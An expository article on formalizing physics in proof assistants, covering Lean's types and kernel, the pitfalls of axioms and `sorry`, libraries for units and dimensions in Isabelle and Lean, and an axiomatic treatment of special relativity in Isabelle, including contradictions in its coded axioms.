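# Formalizing Physics in Lean and Other Proof Assistants

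## What it means to write physics in a proof assistant

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. It checks every step of every proof. The idea goes back to Automath, a language from the late 1960s for writing mathematics that a computer could check. Engineers use proof assistants to verify compilers and processors, and mathematicians have used them to check proofs of several famous theorems. Physicists started later and in smaller numbers. For a little over a decade, they have been formalizing parts of optics, relativity, thermodynamics and quantum theory, mostly in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

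Formalizing a definition, statement or proof means writing it in the language of a proof assistant. A physicist who formalizes a derivation has to name every object, state every assumption and supply every step, including those that a journal article skips. The proof assistant then checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it cannot determine whether the assumptions hold in the physical world.

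### Types, terms and the kernel

The basic notion in Lean is the type. A type resembles a set, and its elements are called terms. The notation `a : T` means that a is a term of type T, so `m : ℝ` declares that m is a real number. New types can be built from old ones, such as `A × B`, the type of pairs with one member from A and one from B, and `A → B`, the type of functions from A to B. Tooby-Smith (2025) points out in *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics* that physics can have its own types, such as a type of electric fields.

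In Lean, a proposition P is also a type, and its terms are the proofs of P, so proving P means constructing a term of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. A proof of "P implies Q" is then a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on the theorem-proving AI system AlphaProof, gives the example of proving that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q, so the entire proof is a function that returns the pair in the opposite order. Lean checks the proof by checking that this function has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a piece of text.

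Long proofs are tedious to write as raw terms, so proof assistants offer tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. While the user works, Lean displays the available hypotheses and the remaining goals. Some tactics take a single small step, while others solve a whole class of problems. For example, the tactic `ring` proves identities such as a(b + c) = ca + ba, which follow from the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication.

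The finished term goes to the kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects each proof. Lean's kernel is a few thousand lines of code, according to Douglas (2026) in *Axioms for physical reasoning*. Any code outside the kernel, including tactics, can be faulty without letting a false theorem through. The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever found it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had produced. It is 13 million lines long, and Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) remark in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that a human would struggle to review it.

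The kernel is still a program and can have bugs. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (28 July 2026) describe one that let a maliciously written program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, although it had a different one, so running a proof through a second checker gives some extra assurance. For physicists working in good faith, such bugs are a minor worry compared with the others in this section.

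In an unfinished Lean proof, the word `sorry` can stand in for a missing part. It closes the open goal so that the rest of the file still compiles, and Lean prints a warning. `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, from which anything follows, so a theorem that depends on it remains unproved. The `sorry` can be several files away from the theorem. The manual of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, recommends checking for this with the command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, which lists every axiom on which the proof depends. A finished theorem normally depends only on standard axioms. Lean's reference manual names three that matter for mathematics: a form of the axiom of choice, the rule that two propositions which imply each other are equal, and a rule for grouping equivalent terms together.

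### Lean, Isabelle and Rocq

Most new formal physics is written in Lean, largely because of Mathlib, a community library that supplies calculus, algebra and geometry that physicists would otherwise spend years formalizing. On 24 September 2026, Mathlib's statistics page listed 137,019 definitions, 289,120 theorems and 772 contributors. Reviewers check each contribution for generality and fit before accepting it. Physlib, a shared physics library in Lean, builds on Mathlib.

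Isabelle is older than Lean. Its main version, Isabelle/HOL, uses higher-order logic instead of Lean's dependent type theory, and it does not treat a proof as a term whose type represents the theorem. As in Lean, a small kernel checks whatever the rest of the system produces. Isabelle's users publish in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed online collection, where Tooby-Smith finds three entries on aspects of special relativity.

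Rocq, formerly Coq, is based on the same family of type theories as Lean. *Theorem prover Arend* (2026) lists two of Rocq's milestones: the four-colour theorem, on colouring maps so that neighbouring regions differ, and the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups with a very long proof. In physics, Rocq has been used for parts of special relativity and for much work on quantum programs.

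Tooby-Smith argues that physicists should settle on one system, and that it should be Lean, because physics rarely needs the unusual logical foundations for which some mathematicians choose another prover. One drawback is that Lean freely allows definitions that no computer can execute, which suits mathematicians better than it suits people who want to run their formulas. Krippendorf and colleagues add that if the community ever moves to another system, large bodies of AI-written Lean proofs may be hard to transfer.

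### A particle and its kinetic energy

Krippendorf and colleagues give an example small enough to follow in full. It concerns a particle that moves along a line, slowly compared with light. The code first introduces a type of such particles:

```
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

A structure bundles several pieces of data into one object. Two of the fields here are numbers, and the third, `mass_pos`, is a proof that the mass is greater than zero. A proof can be a field because proofs are terms like any others. Constructing a `Particle` requires this proof, so nobody can construct one with mass −1.

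Next comes the definition of the kinetic energy of a particle p as `1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2`, the familiar ½mv². Then the theorem:

```
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) :
    0 ≤ kineticEnergy p
```

In words, the kinetic energy of every particle p is at least zero. The proof uses three tactics. First, `unfold kineticEnergy` replaces the name with its definition, so the goal becomes 0 ≤ ½mv². Next, `have hm := p.mass_pos` takes the proof that m is positive, which is stored in p, and adds it to the available hypotheses. Finally, `positivity`, a tactic designed for goals of this form, closes the goal using the facts that ½ and m are positive and that the square of a real number is never negative. The tactics produce a proof term, which the kernel checks.

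Every assumption is now visible, so a reader can check what each one does. Without the third field, which requires the mass to be positive, the theorem would be false, since m = −1 and v = 1 give an energy of −½. But this assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, because the theorem would also hold for a mass of zero.

Krippendorf and colleagues use the example to separate three questions that a physicist reading a checked result might easily run together.

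*Does the proof establish the statement?* Yes, and here the machine's answer is enough.

The kernel cannot check whether a statement expresses the intended physics. If the author had forgotten the factor ½ and defined `kineticEnergy` as mv², the same proof would still work, but the definition would not be kinetic energy. It helps to prove further facts that only the right definition satisfies. For example, the derivative of kinetic energy with respect to velocity should be the momentum mv, but the faulty definition gives 2mv. Such tests leave less room for error, but a person still has to read the definition.

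The kinetic energy formula ½mv² is very nearly correct for a thrown ball. For a particle moving at six-tenths of the speed of light c, it gives 0.18mc², while special relativity gives 0.25mc². The proof of a theorem about the formula is equally valid in both cases, so it can't show whether the formula describes nature. Only experiment, together with a physicist's judgment about which regime applies, can show where ½mv² is accurate enough.

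Formalization therefore changes what a reviewer has to check. In *AxQM*, a set of machine-checkable problems from a quantum computing textbook, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) describe the reviewer's remaining task as deciding whether the formal statement has its claimed meaning. This takes much less reading than a long proof, but in physics it is harder than it sounds, because textbooks move between a physical object and the mathematics that models it, and no proof assistant can check the step between them, even in principle. In Tooby-Smith's example, the states of a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, and the values of the Higgs field both belong to the space of pairs of complex numbers. The two spaces are mathematically the same, so an author has to convey their physical difference through names, documentation and the way the types are set up.

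### Where a formal theory begins

The goal of axiomatizing physics is much older than proof assistants. In 1900 David Hilbert gave a lecture in Paris, *Mathematical Problems*, with a list of 23 problems for the new century. The sixth, which followed from his recent work on the axioms of geometry, was "to treat in the same manner, by means of axioms," the physical sciences "in which mathematics plays an important part", starting with probability theory and mechanics. Hilbert also wanted mathematicians to test whether each new axiom in a theory was compatible with the existing ones, and complained that physicists left this to experiment and intuition.

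Hilbert did not think that science starts from the bottom, with axioms for everything, so formal physics may not have to either. Corry's historical study *Hilbert's 6th Problem* describes the axiomatic method as Hilbert's tool for examining theories that were already well established. It quotes a remark from a 1905 course that science is not built like a house, with the foundations laid first, but secures comfortable rooms and shores up the foundations when they begin to give.

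Some formalizations of physics start from a full axiom system for a theory, such as special relativity or a quantum field theory, and derive consequences from it. Others start from less fundamental assumptions, such as the equations used in a particular calculation, and formalize the reasoning from there. The second kind shows that the conclusion holds if the equations do, which is useful even when nobody can derive the equations from more basic principles.

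The theory of ordinary superconductors is an example of such a cut. Yin and colleagues identify two physical assumptions behind it, an effective attraction between electrons and a restriction to a simplified class of quantum states. Neither has a complete rigorous justification. Together they lead to a definite mathematical expression for the energy, and every later step can be rigorous, including the derivation of the temperature at which superconductivity begins. A formalization could start from that expression and state the two assumptions explicitly.

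*Formalization of QFT* (2026) identifies the looser level of rigour at which much of the physics literature deliberately works as a serious barrier to formalization. Tooby-Smith instead holds that a step needs a well-defined formulation but not a rigorous justification. Setting an awkward term in an equation to zero may be hard to defend, but it is easy to formalize by adding the hypothesis that the term equals zero. The rough use of "approximately" is harder to formalize. A physicist may accept replacing 800 by 1,000, and 1,200 by 1,000, but not 1,200 by 800, and no ordinary notion of equality works that way. Here the author has to state an explicit bound on the error before the proof assistant is of any use.

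Tooby-Smith's line seems the right one, though the assumptions also need to be useful. Assumptions that are too narrow give a theorem nobody else can apply, while very general ones may put the interesting calculation years away. The choice isn't final, because a later author can prove that a deeper theory satisfies the assumptions, or yields them in some limit, and every earlier result then carries over. Hilbert asked for such a link in 1900, when he called for mathematicians to derive the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms.

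### Hypotheses and axioms

Wherever the argument begins, its physical assumptions must enter the Lean code, either as hypotheses in the statement of a particular theorem or as axioms, which the author adds to the whole system without proof using the `axiom` command. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage axioms for physics, and the kinetic-energy example shows why.

If the structure had omitted `mass_pos`, a particle would be just a mass and a velocity, and any two real numbers would define one. Adding an axiom that every particle has positive mass would then create a contradiction, because anyone could construct a particle with mass −1 and use the axiom to prove 0 < −1. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean would accept a proof that 1 = 2, or a proof of any physical claim, in any file that imported this one. The same assumption can instead be a hypothesis of a theorem, which would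 state that if p has positive mass, its kinetic energy is not negative. The theorem would not apply to the particle of mass −1, and nothing else in the library would change.

Hypotheses can also contradict one another. The resulting theorem is then vacuously true, because nothing satisfies its conditions, but the contradiction affects only that theorem and any results that rely on it. An example that satisfies all the hypotheses proves that they are compatible. For the structure above, a particle with mass 1 and velocity 0 is enough. This is a simple instance of what Hilbert demanded. For a serious theory, constructing an object that satisfies the axioms can be far harder, and may be the main achievement of a project.

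According to the Lean reference manual, axioms let an author explore the consequences of an idea before investing the time to construct a model or prove a theorem. Douglas uses them in formalizing the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact account of how a certain quantum field theory behaves at low energies, which physicists trust but nobody can yet prove from first principles. Douglas reserves the `axiom` command for mathematics, and for the simplest case of the solution uses it for five classical theorems that have textbook proofs. The physics takes the form of eight named hypotheses, H0 to H7, and any theorem that uses one includes it in its statement. `#print axioms` therefore lists the mathematics that still lacks a formal proof, and a physicist who wants to dispute the physics can find it in the theorem's statement.

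## Units and dimensions: Isabelle's library of physical quantities and its Lean counterparts

The particle in the previous section had a mass and a velocity that were both real numbers, so Lean would have accepted `p.mass + p.velocity`, which has no physical meaning. Physicists avoid such mistakes by keeping track of dimensions. The dimension of a quantity is its kind: length, mass, time, or a product of powers of these. A unit is a standard amount of that kind, such as the metre or the foot for length. Adding or equating two quantities makes sense only if they have the same dimension.

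Mixing up two units of the same dimension is a different mistake, and it can be just as serious. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because ground software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds where the interface specified newton-seconds, as Allen (2026) recounts in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*. Both units measure impulse, so checking dimensions alone would not have caught the error.

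### The period of a pendulum

Dimensions can also help to find a formula. Suppose that the period T of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing back and forth once, depends only on its length L, the gravitational acceleration g and the mass m of the bob, and that it is a product of powers:

T = C · L^a · g^b · m^c

Here C is a pure number. The left side has the dimension of time. On the right, L^a contributes length^a and m^c contributes mass^c. Since g is a length divided by a time squared, g^b contributes length^b · time^(−2b). The exponents on the two sides must match:

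- length: 0 = a + b
- time: 1 = −2b
- mass: 0 = c

So a = 1/2, b = −1/2 and c = 0, and the formula becomes T = C√(L/g). The period does not depend on the mass, and a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. Dimensional analysis cannot determine C, but Newton's laws give C = 2π for small swings, so a one-metre pendulum has a period of about two seconds.

The Buckingham Pi theorem generalizes this calculation without assuming that the formula is a product of powers. Each of n quantities has a vector listing the exponents of its dimensions, and r is the number of linearly independent vectors among them. Any dimensionally correct relation between the quantities is then equivalent to a relation between n − r independent dimensionless products. The pendulum has four quantities (T, L, g and m) and three independent vectors, which leaves one product, T√(g/L). This product must be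 constant because there are no others for it to depend on. If the angle of release θ also matters, there are five quantities and two dimensionless products, because θ is itself dimensionless. The theorem then gives T√(g/L) = f(θ) for some unknown function f. A pendulum released from 90 degrees takes about 18% longer per swing than one released from a small angle.

Allen proves the theorem in Lean for any number of quantities. *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (Botta and Jansson, 2026) formalizes the basic notions of dimensional analysis in Idris, a language with types like Lean's.

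### Foster and Wolff's library in Isabelle

*A Sound Type System for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements* (Foster and Wolff, 2020), an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, formalizes the international systems of quantities and units. A dimension is a function that assigns an integer exponent to each of the seven base quantities, which are length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. In that order, velocity is (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and force is (1, 1, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying two dimensions adds their exponents, and inverting one negates them. The library proves that dimensions form an Abelian group under multiplication, so order and grouping do not matter, multiplying by the dimensionless element changes nothing, and every dimension has an inverse.

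For Isabelle to reject a faulty formula automatically, the dimension has to be part of the quantity's type, but types in Isabelle/HOL cannot contain values such as a list of exponents. In the paper on the library, *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (2023), Foster and Wolff get around this by defining one type for each base quantity. Each type has a single element that carries no information, so the type serves only as a label. Two further constructions produce labels for the product of two dimensions and the inverse of one. The library can calculate the list of exponents for any label from its parts.

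A quantity has a type such as ℝ[L, SI], a real number with the dimension of length in SI units. Addition in Isabelle requires two arguments of the same type. A time has type ℝ[T, SI], so Isabelle rejects the sum of a length and a time before any proof begins. Multiplication needs a special operation, which takes quantities with dimensions D₁ and D₂ and returns one with dimension D₁·D₂.

A speed multiplied by a time is a length, but its type is ℝ[L·T⁻¹·T, SI], which Isabelle treats as different from ℝ[L, SI]. Even "distance = speed × time" is therefore a type error. To solve this, the library adds a second relation, ≅, that can compare quantities of different types. x ≅ y means that x and y have equal magnitudes and equal lists of exponents. Foster and Wolff supply two methods for proving this. `si-simp` simplifies the magnitudes and exponents using algebraic rules, and `si-calc` also computes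 the exponents by running code. For example, `si-calc` proves in one step that (metre · second⁻¹) · second ≅ metre.

Users who prefer the ordinary equals sign can apply the function `dnorm`, which converts a quantity to the standard form of its dimension. An extension to Isabelle's type checking computes that form. `dnorm` compares the lists of exponents itself and returns zero if they differ, so a bug in the extension could not cause five metres to be converted to five seconds.

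The second label in the type, SI, names the system of units. An impulse in imperial units has a different type from one in SI units, so adding or equating the two is also a type error. To convert between systems, the user supplies seven positive factors, one for each base quantity, and the library multiplies the number by each factor raised to the matching exponent. The length factor from international yards to metres is 0.9144, so a cubic yard is 0.9144³, or about 0.7646, cubic metres. Conversions can be composed and inverted, so the library can convert from one system to another through SI.

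Keeping the systems apart matters because even a word like "yard" can mean different lengths in different systems. Foster and Wolff give the international yard as 0.9144 metres, an older British yard as about 0.9143992 metres and an American one as about 0.9144018 metres.

### Dimensions as data and as types in Lean

Lean's types can contain values, so a Lean library can put the exponents directly into the type of a quantity. Tyler Josephson's group of chemical engineers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, tried this and gave it up. In *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead treat a physical variable as a number paired with a dimension. As in Isabelle, a dimension is a function from base dimensions to exponents, and they prove that dimensions form an Abelian group. The user chooses the base dimensions, which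 can include currency, and the type of number used for exponents. Formulas such as the pendulum's can therefore use fractional exponents, whereas Foster and Wolff's users would have to square both sides. Bobbin, Jones and colleagues also implement the Pi theorem and prove that the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict turbulence, is dimensionless.

Because the dimension is data, a velocity and a time have the same type, so Lean accepts their sum, but the dimension of that sum is unclear. Bobbin (2022), in *Dimensional Analysis Community Input*, asked other Lean users how to define addition. The eventual solution uses Hilbert's epsilon operator, which picks some object with a stated property without specifying which one. The property here is that a dimension added to itself gives the same dimension. This implies nothing about the sum of two different dimensions, so a user can write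 "velocity + time = force" but cannot prove that the dimensions agree.

Mistakes can therefore go unnoticed until late. The group's main example is the Lennard-Jones potential, V = 4ε((σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶), a model of the energy of two molecules at distance r. Lean accepts a temperature in place of r, and the mistake shows up only when someone tries to prove that the result is an energy. A mistake in a definition may never show up. In an August 2025 draft of the paper, Bobbin and colleagues define luminous efficacy, a measure of visible light per unit of power, with seconds cubed in the denominator, although in the SI they belong in the numerator. The definition doesn't check the constant against a stated dimension, so nothing in the design catches the error.

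The mathematician Terence Tao put dimensions into types in a small library, *Analysis.Misc.UnitsSystem*, where `Scalar d` is the type of quantities with dimension d. Lean can carry out arithmetic inside types when it compares them. The exponents for mass and speed add up to those for momentum, so `Mass * Speed` and `Momentum` are the same type, which avoids most of the trouble with L·T⁻¹·T. If this arithmetic doesn't show that two dimensions are equal, the user has to insert a cast, an explicit conversion from one type to the other. For longer algebra, users can also move quantities of every dimension into one large algebraic structure, where `ring` and other standard tactics work.

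Walck (2025) started the thread *physical units* on the Lean community's forum to ask whether anyone was working on dimensions and units. Tao explained there that fractional exponents would require extra casts, because Lean does not normally unfold the arithmetic of fractions when it compares types. Eric Wieser supplied a command that makes Lean do so, and Tao adopted it. Bobbin said that the Maryland group had abandoned typed quantities because even v = x/t needed a cast. Wieser replied that Lean should automatically recognize velocity and length/time as equal. Tao's library suggests that Wieser was right and that the problem was in the group's code rather than in Lean.

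*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends Tao's library to a system with seven base units. The resulting library is called PhysLib but is a separate project from Physlib. It supports 200 problems from university physics and physics competitions, which AI systems try to prove. A typical statement gives each quantity with its unit, such as a charge of one nanocoulomb, then the relevant law, and finally the answer to prove. Many of the proofs begin with the lemma `Scalar.val_inj`, which reduces an equation between two quantities of the same dimension to an equation between their numbers. Ordinary arithmetic tactics can then finish the proof. Some casts remain visible to the user. In a problem about a capacitor, the capacitance C is `(q/V).cast h`, where h is the assumption that capacitance has the dimension of charge divided by voltage.

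### Physlib's definition of a dimension

Physlib, then called PhysLean, starts from the effect of changing units. In the discussion that Walck opened, Tooby-Smith defined a dimensional quantity as one whose value depends on the choice of units. Its dimension describes how the value changes when the units do. Going from metres to centimetres multiplies the number for a length by 100 and that for an area by 100². Foster and Wolff's rule for converting a quantity thus defines its dimension in Physlib. The base dimensions are length, time, mass, charge and temperature. Tooby-Smith was unconvinced that the mole should be one of them.

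In this approach, an equation is dimensionally correct if its truth does not depend on the choice of units. Physlib calls this property `IsDimensionallyCorrect`, and users can prove or refute it for a particular equation. For the pendulum, this definition gives the same conditions as counting exponents. Suppose a change of units multiplies the numerical values of all lengths by λ, all times by τ and all masses by μ. The left side of T = C · L^a · g^b · m^c is then multiplied by τ, and the right side by λ^(a+b) · τ^(−2b) · μ^c. These factors are equal for all λ, τ and μ only if a + b = 0, −2b = 1 and c = 0, which are the three equations from before.

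In August 2025, Physlib introduced the metre with Lean's `axiom` command. Tooby-Smith's reason was that no particular length is special in mathematics, and that people had historically picked one using a reference stick. Wieser recommended the `opaque` command instead, which introduces a name and hides its value without adding an axiom. Tooby-Smith liked that, with `axiom`, the `#print axioms` command would list the real-world standards a theorem relied on, but conceded that the risk of a contradiction mattered more.

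### Checking by type and checking by proof

With dimensions in the types, Lean rejects E = mc as soon as a user writes it, and accepts E = mc² with no further work. But every typed library needs a way to extract the bare number from a quantity, which in Lean is usually `.val`. Tooby-Smith pointed out that `E.val = m.val * c.val` passes the type check, although it is the same wrong equation. An equation between numbers can hold in one system of units and fail in another. If E and mc had the same numerical value with lengths in metres, switching to centimetres would multiply the value of E by 10,000 and the value of mc by 100.

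Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, who wrote the typed library *lean units*, answered that nobody should write physics with bare numbers when quantities are available. Tooby-Smith replied that Lean cannot enforce this. A successful type check guarantees correct dimensions only if the author has kept to operations that track them, and a person has to check that.

Physlib's property covers both ways of writing the equation. A user can prove it for `E.val = m.val * c.val ^ 2`, where the types do not track dimensions, and refute it for the version without the square. Later proofs can use the resulting theorem to switch to more convenient units. The method also extends to calculus. In Physlib, a user can prove that the derivative of position with respect to time has the dimension of length divided by time, while Moreira-Rosa's library makes this part of the definition of a derivative.

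In September 2025, Tooby-Smith called such proofs "very cumbersome", but within a day Physlib had examples with typed quantities that needed only one line.

Physlib also cannot convert kelvin to degrees Celsius, because its changes of units only multiply and this conversion subtracts 273.15. Tooby-Smith doubted that dimensional analysis makes sense for scales with an offset like this. The ratio of an energy to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature is dimensionless and should be the same number in any units, but it changes if Fahrenheit readings replace Celsius ones. Foster and Wolff's library treats Celsius as an input format, adding 273.15 to the number entered to get a temperature in kelvin.

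Allen connects the two approaches with a small programming language in which every quantity has a unit in its type. A theorem about the whole language, proved in Lean, establishes that if a well-typed program names no particular unit, rescaling its inputs rescales its output exactly as the output's type prescribes. Type-checking such a program therefore does give a theorem of the kind Tooby-Smith wanted. The condition about naming units replaces the user's discipline, because a program can only get a bare number out of a length by dividing it by a particular unit such as the metre. Programs that convert between units have a weaker guarantee, which requires the rescaling to treat all units of one dimension alike, so that doubling the metre also doubles the foot. Allen shows that this requirement cannot be weakened.

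The theorem covers only programs in Allen's language, not arbitrary statements in Lean. For routine calculations in one system of units, types are the better choice because they catch most mistakes without extra work. A library like Physlib also has to state results about derivatives, integrals and changes of units, for which it needs the proofs as well.

### What dimension checks miss

A pure number has no dimension, so dimension checks cannot detect an incorrect one. The pendulum formula still passes every check above without its factor of 2π, but it then gives a one-metre pendulum a period of 0.32 seconds instead of two.

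Published examples contain errors of this kind. Li and colleagues print a formal proof that the electric force on a charge of 5 nanocoulombs from two others a few centimetres away is (9/32)·10⁻²² newtons. Coulomb's law gives (9/32)·10⁻⁴. Entering Coulomb's constant as 9·10⁻⁹ instead of 9·10⁹ would produce exactly this discrepancy. Another of their problems sets a temperature to 1.8 · 15 + 273.15 kelvin, and two AI systems proved the resulting theorem. The factor 1.8 is used to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and 273.15 is used to convert Celsius to kelvin, but no standard conversion combines them in this way. In Isabelle, Foster and Wolff show one ounce converted to about 37.8 grams, which is a twelfth of a pound. An ordinary ounce is a sixteenth of a pound, or 28.35 grams.

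A checker can detect some wrong conversion factors because they contradict other declarations. In Allen's example, a program declares a yard to be 3 feet, a foot to be 0.3048 metres and, through a typing error, a yard to be 0.9 metres. The first two declarations make a yard 0.9144 metres, which contradicts the third. Allen's verified checker uses exact arithmetic to find any such contradiction, but it accepts a wrong factor that appears only once, because nothing contradicts it.

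Dimensions also cannot show that an equation is the right law for the situation. The capacitor problem from Lean4Physics takes C = q/V as a hypothesis, which leaves only arithmetic to prove. In *PhysLib*, a discussion opened by Josephson (2025), Physlib contributor ZhiKai Pong objected that "Formalizing arithmetic is not formalizing physics". Pong would have wanted a derivation from electromagnetism of why charge is proportional to voltage.

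Finally, different physical quantities can share a dimension. Torque, the turning effect of a force, and energy are both a force times a distance. Foster and Wolff prove in their library that joule ≅ newton · metre. The two sides have labels of different form, so Isabelle at first rejects the sum of an energy and a torque, but accepts it after `dnorm` is applied, as with L·T⁻¹·T and L. Part of the cause is that the SI treats angles as dimensionless, with the radian equal to one metre per metre. If angle had its own dimension, torque could be energy per angle, which would have a different dimension from energy. Foster and Wolff mention proposals for such a dimension but follow the current SI.

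Moreira-Rosa's library provides another remedy by allowing two units with the same dimensions to remain distinct, such as the hertz, for cycles per second, and the becquerel, for radioactive decays per second. Lean then reports an error if the user adds them without explicitly converting one to the other. The same method would separate torque from energy, but the author of each formula would have to decide when a conversion makes physical sense, as when a torque acting through an angle does work.

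## Special relativity from axioms in Isabelle

Deriving an equation from stated assumptions takes more work than checking the dimensions of one already written down. Special relativity was one of the first large physical theories for which anyone tried this in a proof assistant. In 1905, Albert Einstein based the theory on two principles. The laws of nature are the same for every inertial observer, meaning one who moves in a straight line at constant speed, and light travels at the same speed whether or not its source is moving. These principles imply that moving clocks run slow and that no observer can overtake light.

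A formalization of special relativity can define spacetime by coordinates and calculate, as most textbooks do, or it can state axioms about observers, light and events and derive the rest. Two groups working in Isabelle have started from axioms. The coordinate approach is more familiar and makes the axioms easier to follow.

### Coordinates and the twin paradox

In the coordinate approach, an event is a list of four real numbers (t, x, y, z), one for its time and three for its position. With time in years and distance in light-years, the speed of light is 1. For two events whose coordinates differ by Δt, Δx, Δy and Δz, the Minkowski metric gives the number

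Δt² − Δx² − Δy² − Δz²

If this number is positive, its square root is the proper time, the time that passes on a clock travelling steadily from one event to the other. Inertial observers disagree about the four differences but agree about this number. The linear changes of coordinates that preserve it form the Lorentz group. Physlib takes this approach to the Lorentz group and the twin paradox.

Suppose one twin stays at home for 10 years while the other flies away and back at 0.6 times the speed of light. In coordinates (t, x), with y and z omitted, the traveller departs at (0, 0), turns around at (5, 3) and returns at (10, 0). The clock at home advances by √(10² − 0²) = 10 years. Each leg takes √(5² − 3²) = 4 years on the traveller's clock, so the traveller ages only 8 years. The twins' situations differ because only the traveller turns around, so the result is not a paradox even though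 each twin sees the other moving.

Once the definitions are in place, the proof is arithmetic, but the formula needs the hypothesis that the traveller is slower than light. At twice the speed of light, the traveller would turn around at (5, 10), and each leg would take √(25 − 100) years. Mathlib defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so without the hypothesis Lean would accept a proof that this traveller does not age at all. With a suitable set of axioms, the hypothesis can be proved instead of assumed.

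### The Budapest axioms

A group of logicians at the Alfréd Rényi Institute in Budapest, including Hajnal Andréka and István Németi, has spent years rebuilding relativity in first-order logic, where statements can cover all numbers or all bodies but not all sets of them. *An Axiom System for General Relativity Complete with respect to Lorentzian Manifolds* (2013) describes the aim as finding simple and convincing axioms from which every surprising prediction follows as a theorem. In 2012 the group began to check its proofs in Isabelle with Mike Stannett of the University of Sheffield. Stannett and Németi reported the first result in *Using Isabelle to verify special relativity, with application to hypercomputation theory* (2012).

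The theory is about bodies and quantities. Quantities are the numbers used for coordinates and speeds, and they form an ordered field, so they can be added, multiplied, divided and compared. The basic relation W(m, b, p) means that observer m sees body b at the location p, a point in m's own four coordinates. Let space²(p, q) and time²(p, q) be the squares of the distance and the time between two locations. For all inertial observers m and k, the axioms are:

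- **AxPh (light):** there is a speed c_m > 0 such that some photon passes through both p and q exactly when space²(p, q) = c_m² · time²(p, q).
- **AxEv (shared events):** for every location p there is a location q such that, for every body b, W(m, b, p) holds exactly when W(k, b, q) does.
- **AxSelf (observers at rest):** if W(m, m, p), then the three space coordinates of p are zero.
- **AxSym (symmetry):** if two events are simultaneous for both m and k, then m and k agree on the distance between them.
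- **AxEuclidean (square roots):** for every quantity x ≥ 0 there is a quantity r ≥ 0 with r² = x.

AxPh makes the speed of light the same in every direction for each observer, but it does not require different observers to measure the same speed. A separate axiom, AxEuclidean, guarantees square roots because first-order logic cannot single out the real numbers. The rational numbers also form an ordered field, but they do not contain √2.

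Keeping the axioms separate shows which ones a theorem needs. Stannett and Németi conclude that confirming a result by experiment provides no evidence about an axiom that isn't used to prove it.

In Isabelle the axioms are assumptions of a *class*. Every theorem proved in that class is conditional on them, so they are hypotheses in the sense of the first section.

### Why no observer moves faster than light

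The theorem concerns an inertial observer m who sees another inertial observer k at two different locations, e and f. It states that

space²(e, f) ≤ c_m² · time²(e, f)

so k does not move faster than what m measures as the speed of light. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. An example with c_m = 1 and one space coordinate left out shows how it works.

1. Suppose m sees k at e = (0, 0, 0) and at f = (1, 2, 0), having covered two light-years in one year. The locations that a light ray can connect to e form a cone, the light cone at e, and f lies outside it.
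2. Some plane through e and f touches the cone along a single line. Here that line runs from e through g = (1, 1/2, √3/2). Any displacement in the plane has the form αf + βg, and for it space² − time² = 3α². This is zero only if α = 0, so light in this plane can travel only parallel to the line eg.
3. Now take k's point of view. By AxSelf, e and f both lie on k's time axis. The location g does not, because e, f and g are not on one line.
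4. In a plane that contains k's time axis, light can travel in two directions, left and right. At least one of the two light rays through f therefore crosses the line eg, at some location z.
5. Back in m's view, the ray fz is still a light ray in the plane from step 2, so it must be parallel to eg. But it meets eg at z, and f is not on eg. Parallel lines cannot do that.

The √3 in step 2 shows why the proof needs square roots. With only rational coordinates, the point g would not exist.

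Changing viewpoints, as in steps 3 and 5, requires a function that converts one observer's coordinates into another's. The code assumes that this function maps straight lines to straight lines and light cones to light cones. Stannett and Németi write that this can be proved but that they assume it "for now". It is still an assumption in the Archive of Formal Proofs version, *No Faster-Than-Light Observers* (Stannett, 2026).

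In the code, the proof uses AxSelf, the assumptions about the conversion function and several about tangent planes. It never uses AxEv or AxSym, and it takes only the symbol c from AxPh. The 2012 paper uses AxEv to show that k sees itself at e and f, but the code derives this from the conversion function.

The result covers only observers. Stannett and Németi note that it may not be provable for other kinds of bodies, so these axioms may not rule out faster-than-light particles.

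### Contradictions in the Isabelle code

Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's developers, announced this proof as the archive's first entry in mathematical physics. The argument above works on paper, but the Isabelle theorem is vacuously true because the axioms as coded contradict one another.

One contradiction comes from the definition of a body. The code defines a body by two yes-or-no values, which record whether it is a photon and whether it is an inertial observer. Only four bodies are therefore possible, and two of them are photons. When p = q, AxPh requires a photon at every location. Since there are only two photons, the same one must be present at two of any three different moments on an observer's time axis. AxPh then requires 0 = c² · time², although neither c nor the time between those two moments is zero. Assuming that there are no observers would not avoid the contradiction, because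 two of the four bodies are inertial observers by definition.

AxSym has a different problem. Its informal statement is about the distance between two *events*, but the code identifies each event only by a *body* present there. The axiom also applies when m and k are the same observer. It then requires the distance between any two bodies to stay constant, which is false for two photons that leave one point in opposite directions.

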